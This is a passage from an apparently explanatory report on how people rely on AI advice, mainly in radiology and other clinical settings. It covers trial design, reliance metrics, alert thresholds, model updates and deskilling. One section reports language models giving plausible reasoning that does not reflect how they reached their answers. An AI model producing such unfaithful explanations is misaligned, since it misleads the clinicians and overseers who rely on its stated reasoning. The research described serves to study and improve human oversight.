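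Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white offenders shrank from 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with both the AI and the chart. The gap between male and female offenders shrank similarly, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0. People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. They found the AI harder to use with the chart, rating its usability 65.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 without it.

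Differences in the number of decisions could explain the apparent gain in fairness. People who decided eight cases alone judged only four offenders from each ethnic group. Even someone who treats both groups alike may get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. For an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, luck produces an average gap of about 27 points with four offenders in each group, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are about this large or smaller.

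Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests they did. Participants' decisions to deny parole were also right more often with the chart (63%) than without it (53%) or alone (45%), although these averages rest on few denials per person. To learn whether the chart makes people fairer, researchers would have to give participants the same number of cases in every condition.

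### Right advice for the wrong reasons

An explanation may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked language models whether one thing was bigger than another, then separately asked the same question with the two reversed. The models sometimes answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how these models reason, reports that changing the order of multiple-choice options could also change a model's answer, and that the model would then give logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order.

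A radiologist should check an explanation against the scan. A coherent explanation is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because models can write coherent arguments for wrong answers.

People also overlook bad reasons when the answer is right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes a study in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation did not at first doubt the decision, but tried to make sense of the explanation. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in the text. A flawed explanation does no harm when the decision is correct, but it may be a sign that the AI will get other cases wrong. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine, and an AI learns to label any scan from that machine "suspicious". Its labels would often be right, but it could miss a very ill patient scanned on the ordinary machine.

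On moral questions, where often no answer is clearly right, people may care more about the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of choices, participants chose to consult the chatbot that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. In 31%, they chose the one that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured, and in 29%, the one that matched only the decision. The preference for shared reasons weakened when they chose a chatbot for new tasks. The experiment measured which adviser people wanted, not whether they noticed errors, so it does not show that shared reasons help people judge advice better.

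### Sources and wording

A link to a source can make a claim easier to check than an explanation does, because the reader can compare the claim with something the AI did not write. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

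Links help only if they support the claim and people can check them quickly. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations did not fully support the sentences they accompanied. Those systems are now old, but a designer should still measure how often a new system's citations support its claims. A doctor with a few minutes per patient is unlikely to search a 60-page guideline, so the screen should show the relevant passage beside the claim.

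Wording can affect reliance even when the advice stays the same. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict students' results or strangers' incomes with GPT-4o's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. The researchers found evidence that the explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, even though people learned the correct answer after every decision. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

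The experiment varied how persuasive the explanations were but did not vary their fluency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct test of fluency either. Until there is better evidence, designers have little reason to make advice sound more forceful. They can limit framing effects by reporting successes and failures together, for example "of 100 labels like this one, 73 were right and 27 were wrong".

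### Alerts that staff stop answering

An alert interrupts people, so a false alert does more harm than unnecessary text. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are ill, and flags 90% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. It flags 9 ill patients and about 50 healthy ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct, even though it classifies about 95% of all patients correctly.

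Real systems can do worse. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) examined an alert made by the hospital software company Epic for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert flagged 18% of hospital stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and it missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

If each check takes five minutes, the 58 alerts take nearly five hours, or more than half an hour for each ill patient found. Staff who keep finding that alerts are false learn to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, particularly repeated ones.

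Ignoring some alerts can be a sensible way to save time, but staff can't know in advance which ones are safe to ignore. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people answered about the same percentage of alarms as were true. Nurses who did the same and chose alerts at random would answer 15% of them and find only one or two of the 9 ill patients. Following every alert without thinking is also dangerous, because alerts can recommend the wrong action. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors.

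The designer can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, the probability of illness at which the system interrupts someone, but the system will then miss more ill patients. The table gives invented figures for three thresholds applied to the same 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Alerts that are true | Ill patients found if staff answer every alert | Ill patients found if staff answer only as often as alerts are true |
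|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 50 | 15% | 9 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 7 | 10 | 41% | 7 | 2.9 |
| High | 5 | 2 | 71% | 5 | 3.6 |

If staff answer every alert, they find the largest number of ill patients with the low threshold. If the share of alerts they answer only matches the share that are true, they find the most with the high threshold, even though it flags the fewest patients. The hospital therefore has to measure how staff respond before it can choose a threshold.

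It can then weigh the work needed to find each extra patient. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds up to 2 more ill patients and adds 40 false alerts, or at least 20 for each extra patient. At five minutes per alert, that is at least 100 minutes of work per patient, which is probably worthwhile for sepsis but not for a minor condition.

More generally, suppose finding an ill patient brings a benefit *B* and checking a healthy one has a cost *C*. If *p* is the patient's probability of illness, an alert is worth sending when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit is 19 times the cost, the threshold is 5%. This formula treats each alert separately, but a false alert also makes staff less likely to answer the next one, so the best threshold is usually higher.

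The hospital could interrupt someone only for the most likely cases and put the rest on a list that a nurse reviews once an hour. It could also use the alert where illness is more common, so that a larger share of the alerts are true.

### Does it help people tell right advice from wrong?

Every element on the screen should pass the same test. The designer shows people a set of cases, some with wrong advice, both with and without the element, and counts how much of the right advice they follow and how much of the wrong advice they reject. Overall accuracy and users' ratings can't replace these two counts, because accuracy and ratings can both rise when people simply follow the AI more often.

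In the used-car experiment, GPT-5.1 alone was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people could beat it only if they were more than three times as likely to reject its wrong verdicts as its right ones. When they saw only the verdict, they rejected 44% of the wrong verdicts and 32% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. When they also saw the explanations and separate assessments, they rejected 35% and 23%, a ratio of about 1.6. The added information made people rely on the AI more, but their checking was still far from selective enough to improve on it.

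If all a screen element does is make staff rely more on an AI that is more accurate than they are, the hospital should also consider letting the AI decide those cases alone, which would save the time people spend reading the screen.

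## Testing the person and the system together

A hospital can't predict how well its radiologists will do with an AI from the AI's accuracy. It has to test the radiologists alone, the AI alone and both together on the same scans. It also needs measures that can explain a poor result, because a radiologist who ignores the AI's correct labels needs different help from one who accepts its incorrect labels.

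### Setting up the trial

The hospital starts with old scans whose correct diagnoses it knows from biopsies or from the patients' later health. If it uses only biopsied patients, it leaves out people whose tumours everyone missed. It should also avoid cases that the AI helped to diagnose, because the recorded diagnosis may have come from the AI.

The hospital runs the AI on every scan and records its labels. Then it randomly assigns the radiologists to three groups and includes every scan in all three.

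| Group | First reading | Second reading | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | No label | No label | Accuracy without the AI, and how much a second look changes |
| Judging before advice | No label | Label | Which judgements the label changed, for better or worse |
| Planned screen | Label, exactly as the hospital intends to show it | None | How the system is likely to perform in use |

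The group working alone reads each scan twice because, even without advice, people sometimes correct themselves or change their minds by chance. Everett's trial and Rosbach's pathology experiment had no such group.

When a radiologist agrees with a wrong label, the hospital can't tell whether the label misled the radiologist or both made the same mistake unless it has a record of the radiologist's first judgement. The group that judges before seeing the AI's advice provides that record. But recording a first judgement is also a form of cognitive forcing, so this group may rely on the AI less than radiologists who see the label at once. To avoid underestimating this reliance, the hospital can also compare the accuracy of the group using the planned screen with that of the group working alone on the same wrongly labelled scans.

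An accurate AI makes too few errors for researchers to study how people handle them, so researchers often plant some. Planted errors should resemble mistakes the system has actually made, because obvious errors are easier to catch and would make radiologists look more careful than they are.

### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

The simplest measure is how often people end up agreeing with the AI. In the 100-scan example, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 72 scans and disagree on 26, of which the AI gets 18 right and the radiologist 8. Suppose two such radiologists each switch to the AI's label on 13 disputed scans, so that both agree with the AI on 87 scans. If the first switches only when the AI's label is right, that radiologist gets 72 + 13 + 8 = 93 scans right. If the second switches on all 8 wrong labels and only 5 right ones, that radiologist gets 72 + 5 = 77 right.

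The two radiologists also have the same switching rate, 13 out of 26, although one does much better than the AI and the other does worse than when working alone. Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 experiments in their review reported agreement rates and 8 reported switching rates. Neither rate reflects whether the advice was right.

Trust questionnaires are weak in a different way, because people's answers only loosely predict what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their reliance on an AI had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a chatbot, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people relied on it.

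People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, and trusted human experts more. They still relied more on AI, apparently because of social barriers to approaching an expert.

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what people believe about a system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was. A hospital could use it to check whether staff had noticed that a new version was worse. But according to the review, neither a high nor a low score can establish good judgement.

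### Errors repaired and right judgements kept

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance with a pair of numbers, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer words, these are the repair rate and the keeping rate:

repair rate = errors corrected after right advice / all first judgements that were wrong when the advice was right

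keeping rate = right judgements kept against wrong advice / all first judgements that were right when the advice was wrong.

Both rates run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both. Always copying the AI gives a repair rate of 1 and a keeping rate of 0, while always ignoring it gives the reverse. The rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed at the start, because nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

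The wider definition of over-reliance includes some of those cases, so it gives different figures. If the AI is wrong on 10 scans, and the radiologist is right on 8 of them at first but then abandons 4 of those answers, over-reliance is 50% by Schemmer's measure. The wider definition also counts the 2 scans that the radiologist and the AI both got wrong from the start, which makes it 6 out of 10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used the wider definition and 10 used Schemmer's.

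Schemmer and colleagues used their measures to test whether explanations help. They asked 200 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing a text classifier's advice. Half of the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

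| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Keeping rate | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighted words seem to have helped people repair their errors, though the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). The small fall in the keeping rate could have been due to chance. Trust scores were almost identical, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the difference in error repair.

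In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the overall score only because people followed a mostly accurate AI more often. The overall score alone would not have shown this.

### The same radiologist with a good AI and a poor one

The repair and keeping rates can predict how a radiologist will do with a particular AI. Suppose the radiologist in the 100-scan example, who is right on 80 alone, repairs 60% of errors when the label is right and keeps 50% of right judgements when it is wrong. Beside the AI that is right on 90, the final number right is

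72 + 0.6 × 18 + 0.5 × 8 = 86.8.

If the AI is right on only 60 scans, they are both right on 48, only the AI is right on 12, and only the radiologist is right on 32. The final number right is

48 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.5 × 32 = 71.2.

The radiologist makes 6.8 more correct decisions with the better AI than alone and 8.8 fewer with the worse one, despite handling advice the same way. If the AI's accuracy is *p*, the total number of correct decisions is 40 + 52*p*. The AI therefore helps this radiologist only if it is right on more than about 77% of scans. The pair beats the AI alone only if the AI is right on fewer than about 83%, so it achieves complementarity only between these two figures.

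The calculation assumes that the radiologist never changes an answer that matches the label. It also assumes that the radiologist and the AI make errors independently, but that matters little here. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the totals would be 86 and 70. The most doubtful assumption is that the radiologist treats both AIs alike. A radiologist who noticed that the worse AI was often wrong might correct only 30% of their own errors and keep 80% of their right judgements. The total would then be 77.2, which is better than 71.2 but still worse than working alone.

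The same arithmetic shows why results from a trial with many planted errors don't reflect results in use. If the hospital planted enough errors to make half of the labels wrong, the radiologist would get 66 of 100 scans right. The hospital might conclude that the system leads to 14 fewer correct decisions per 100 scans, when the same behaviour with the real AI, which is right 90% of the time, would lead to nearly 7 more.

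Planted errors can also make people look better relative to the AI than they would in normal use. In Schemmer's experiment, participants with highlighted words were 56% accurate after advice, compared with 50% for the AI on the chosen reviews. At the classifier's usual accuracy of 86%, their repair and keeping rates imply that they would have been about 67% accurate, 19 points worse than the AI, assuming independent errors.

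A hospital should therefore use the planted errors to estimate the two rates, then combine them with the AI's real accuracy to predict the results. This correction is imperfect because people may behave differently when errors are common. A radiologist who sees a wrong label every few minutes has reason to check every label, but may stop checking if only a few wrong labels appear each week. The hospital should also run part of the trial with the AI's real labels and compare the results with its prediction.

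### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

A radiologist who gets 86.8 scans right while working with an AI that gets 90 right seems to rely on it too little, since copying every label would have been more accurate. But the same radiologist also accepted 4 wrong labels after first judging those scans correctly, which counts as relying too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual measures produce such contradictions because they judge each decision by how it turned out. They ask instead what a rational person would have done with the information available at the time.

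Suppose the AI marks each label as high or low confidence. Of the 26 disputed scans, 16 have high-confidence labels, 14 of them right, and 10 have low-confidence labels, 4 of them right. A rational radiologist would follow the 16 and reject the 10, which gives 72 + 14 + 6 = 92 correct decisions. That is the most anyone could get right from the confidence marks alone, although it means accepting 2 wrong labels and rejecting 4 right ones.

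The actual radiologist followed the label on 14.8 disputed scans and was right to do so on 10.8 of them. Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible result for someone who follows the AI that often. Here, that person would follow only high-confidence labels, 14.8 of them, and make about 91.1 correct decisions.

| Score | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the better of the person alone and the AI alone | 90 |
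| Benchmark: the best use of both answers and the confidence marks | 92 |
| The best result from following the AI as often as the radiologist did | 91.1 |
| The radiologist's actual result | 86.8 |

The radiologist falls 5.2 decisions short of the benchmark. She loses 0.9 of these by following the AI slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 4.3 by following it on the wrong scans, which they call discrimination loss. To compare different tasks, they divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 2 decisions here.

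The hospital can use this split to decide what to fix. Persuading this radiologist to follow the AI more often would gain less than one correct decision per 100 scans, while helping the radiologist recognise which labels to follow could gain more than four. If a missed tumour does as much harm as ten false alarms, the hospital can also count it ten times in the scoring, and the benchmark will change accordingly.

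Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In Gagan Bansal's experiment with law school test questions, people followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. The reanalysis found that judging first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI but made them slightly worse at telling which predictions to follow. This is another reason to doubt that judging first helps people spot wrong advice.

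The remaining experiment used hotel reviews and an AI that was much better than the participants. Even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by combining their own answers with the AI's, so no change to the screen could have produced much complementarity. A hospital can check for this before it designs a screen, because the calculation needs only the radiologists' unaided answers and the AI's labels.

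The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If the hospital assumed that a perfect radiologist could identify every wrong label, the benchmark would be 98, and the losses would be 3.2 from relying too little and 8 from relying on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues use this kind of figure as an upper limit, and get a lower one by sorting similar cases into groups. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't yet suit estimates such as the percentage of tumour cells, where people can choose a figure between their own and the AI's.

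### How many cases, and whose decisions

A large trial can still contain little evidence about over-reliance. In 100 ordinary scans, only 8 have a wrong label and a right first judgement. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often radiologists keep that judgement, a trial needs nearly 400 such scans in each group. That takes almost 5,000 readings per group, and more if each radiologist's decisions resemble one another. If 30% of the labels were wrong, about 1,600 readings per group would be enough.

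Adding participants does not fully solve this problem if they all see the same few errors. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average, but a result from five wrong labels may depend on peculiarities of those five cases. Five errors are also too few to measure any one person's keeping rate precisely. Someone who was right on two of the five when working alone can only have a rate of 0, 50 or 100%.

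The choice of participants matters as much as their number. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments, and 7 experiments used a simulated AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that only 12 of 41 papers tested a system with the experts it was meant for. This matters because the survey also found that automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own kind of task.

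Experts may also be more stubborn, which does not necessarily make them more discerning. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed two experiments in which each person judged 24 images and received wrong advice on five. One involved 244 people judging art, and the other 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology.

| | Art | Dermatology |
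|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Keeping rate | 67% | 85% |
| Repair rate | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group was hurt less by wrong advice but also corrected far fewer of its errors when the advice was right. The tasks and the AI systems differed, so expertise may not explain the gap. But a trial that tested only deliberately wrong advice would have made this group look better at using advice than it was.

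Payment can make online participants try harder, but often only slightly. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer, so someone who raised their accuracy from 50% to 70% over the 16 reviews would have earned about 38 cents more. Paying the same for every right answer also gives people no reason to worry more about a missed tumour than a false alarm. A trial with lay people should pay according to the harm each error would do. A hospital testing its own radiologists can do better by using realistic cases, the normal workload and the software they will use in practice.

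### Testing what happens when the AI gets worse

Most trials keep the AI's accuracy constant, but an AI may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. Liu proposes a stress test in which researchers measure how people perform with a reliable AI, deliberately make its advice worse, and track how much people's performance drops and whether it recovers.

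The clearest example is an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves with an AI's help. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 decisions. This group chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% in the next five (close to the AI's own accuracy), and 32.8% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so harder positions do not explain the decline.

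Liu summarises such a result as the average share of their earlier performance that people retained. Here they retained 20.8/69.6 = 30% in the first five decisions after the change and 32.8/69.6 = 47% in the last five, an average of 38.5%. People were beginning to adapt, but ten decisions are too few to show whether they would have recovered. Few hospitals would see an AI fail so suddenly or so badly, and a slower decline might be harder to notice.

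Tests of the person and the system together also need to record people's first judgements, made without the AI. In an experiment on planning trips, final accuracy on cases where the AI's advice was wrong ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Much of that variation was present before people saw any advice, and on average the wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the final answers might have blamed the AI for errors caused by the difficulty of the task.

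In an experiment on logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance to estimate it more accurately, but it did not help them handle wrong advice better. A hospital that trains its staff to judge their own ability should therefore still test how they respond when the system gives a wrong label.

Liu's proposal is new, and its evidence comes from existing datasets that Liu inspected while developing the method. Nobody has yet used it to compare two screens in a trial designed for that. A screen could also pass the stress test simply by discouraging people from using the AI. In the art experiment, people who did better with wrong advice tended to do worse with right advice (a correlation of −0.42).

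A hospital could run its own version by giving radiologists a week of cases with the AI's usual labels, then some cases whose labels contain the kinds of error a new scanner might cause. It should report the two sets of results side by side. It should also decide beforehand how large a drop in performance would make it switch the AI off, and how soon someone would have to notice the drop.

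## Watching the system in use: attention, skill and legal duties

The hospital's trial measures how radiologists use the AI during its first days or weeks. Over the following months the radiologists get used to the AI, and the supplier may replace it with a new version. The trial results are then out of date, so the hospital has to keep measuring.

### Errors that hardly ever come

People check automation less when it behaves predictably. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every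 ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

When people only had to monitor, they caught the failures efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The problem therefore seems to come from dividing attention between tasks. A radiologist who dictates reports and answers the phone while checking labels is in a similar position to the people who were also steering.

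A related problem is that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

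A target in a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that most misses of rare targets happen because people stop searching too soon, which also makes them faster. Inattention may explain much of this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

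If an AI's errors behave like rare targets, people will catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 scans in 100 and the radiologist misses 20% of its errors, so 2 get through. A better AI is wrong on 1 scan in 100, but the radiologist now rarely sees an error and misses 80% of them. On average, 0.8 errors per 100 scans get through, so patients are still better off.

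These figures are invented, and the search experiments tested people looking for objects, not for mistakes in a machine's advice. Still, they suggest that a hospital could easily underestimate how many errors get through. If it assumed that radiologists would go on catching 80% of the errors, it would expect 0.2 to get through per 100 scans, when the actual number would be 0.8.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and researchers have found this effect hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included pairing searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people whether they were right. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In breast screening,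 adding extra scans with cancer did not help readers find more cancers than having two people read every scan.

The hospital may do better to have radiologists check only the AI's least confident labels. If most of its errors are among the least confident 10%, radiologists will find an error in nearly 1 in 10 of the scans they check, compared with 1 in 100 if they checked them all, but the errors in the other 90% will go unchecked.

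### When the supplier updates the model

Radiologists who use an AI for months may learn where it tends to fail, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of an AI can make its users less accurate if it makes new errors where they had learned to trust it.

Suppose 20 of every 100 scans come from a portable machine. The AI is wrong on 8 of those and on 2 of the other 80, so it gets 90 right. The radiologist has noticed that the AI errs more often on portable scans, ignores its label on them and gets 16 of the 20 right without it. On the other scans the radiologist follows the label. Together they get 16 + 78 = 94 right, 4 more than the AI alone.

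The supplier then releases a version that is wrong on only 1 of the portable scans but on 5 of the others. On its own, it gets 94 right. The radiologist, who still ignores the label on portable scans, now gets 16 of those and 75 of the others right, for a total of 91. That is three fewer than with the previous version, even though the new AI is more accurate. Checking only the AI's overall accuracy would have missed this drop.

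Before switching versions, the hospital can run both on the same old scans and list the cases that only the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the new version's 5 errors on ordinary scans are all in places where the old version was right, that share is 85 out of 90, or 94%. Staff need to see the list as well as the percentage so they know which habits to drop.

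This is harder with a chatbot, because the company that runs it may change the model without asking its customers. A hospital can ask in its contract for a fixed version and for notice of any change. It should also expect staff to adjust slowly. People in the chess experiment were slow to adjust even when the AI's accuracy collapsed, and most updates are harder to notice than that.

### Whether people lose their own skill

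People who rely on a machine may get worse at doing the task without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it on some days but not others.

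The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow time for doctors to get used to the system. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

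The study was observational, and the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The heavier workload may have led doctors to hurry, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The falls were largest at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand, perhaps partly because chance had raised their earlier results, as it had the flight trainees' best landings. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

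On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This was 2.9 points more than on days without AI in the same months, but the difference could have been due to chance. The result would fit a loss of skill that the AI partly made up for. It would also fit a heavier workload that lowered detection on days with and without AI, with a modest benefit from the AI.

Many earlier trials compared colonoscopy with and without AI and credited the difference to the AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if doctors in such a trial do worse than usual on the days without AI, some of the apparent benefit comes from a decline in the comparison group.

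Newer studies have not found this loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with Medtronic's GI Genius, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a size doctors could measure without waiting for laboratory results.

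| Share of patients with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The evidence from the less experienced doctors was weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

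The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. If so, it may be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability, but a hospital whose system breaks down for a day would still suffer from it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they had never relied on it much.

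Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single centre that had put AI in half of its rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. In those rooms, doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that developers of the AI were on the study team. The doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years.

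The evidence for deskilling in medicine therefore rests mainly on one study. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the findings on colonoscopy inconsistent. None of this research concerns radiologists, or chatbots that can do most of the reasoning.

A hospital can protect itself cheaply against loss of skill by having staff work without the AI on some days and recording their performance. It will need to pool results across doctors, because an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before the AI arrived, so a department could detect such a fall, but a single doctor's record would be too small to show it.

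### Learning from outcomes

People need to find out when a system was right to learn when to trust it, but most laboratory experiments don't give them this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 decisions and no practice. Participants saw the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers.

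Without this feedback, pairs did somewhat worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (*g* = −0.17), and with it they did slightly better (*g* = 0.12), but neither result was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). Pairs given both seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate came from only 24 effects. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes whether to believe them.

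This is only a correlation, because the experiments differed in other ways and none of them gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. In Marusich's experiment, a counterexample, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions even though people got feedback after every decision. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that vary the feedback. Like Kahneman and Klein, they expect people to learn most from feedback when it is quick and accurate and the cases contain reliable cues.

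Hospitals give this feedback unevenly, because false alarms are discovered long before missed tumours are. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have a tumour, and the AI labels 6 of them and 6 healthy patients "suspicious". The radiologist follows every label, so 12 patients have a biopsy, and 6 of the biopsies find no tumour. The other 88 patients go home, 4 of them with a tumour. As far as the radiologist can see, half of the "suspicious" labels were wrong and all of the "normal" labels were right. The radiologist would naturally learn to dismiss more alarms, and would then miss more tumours.

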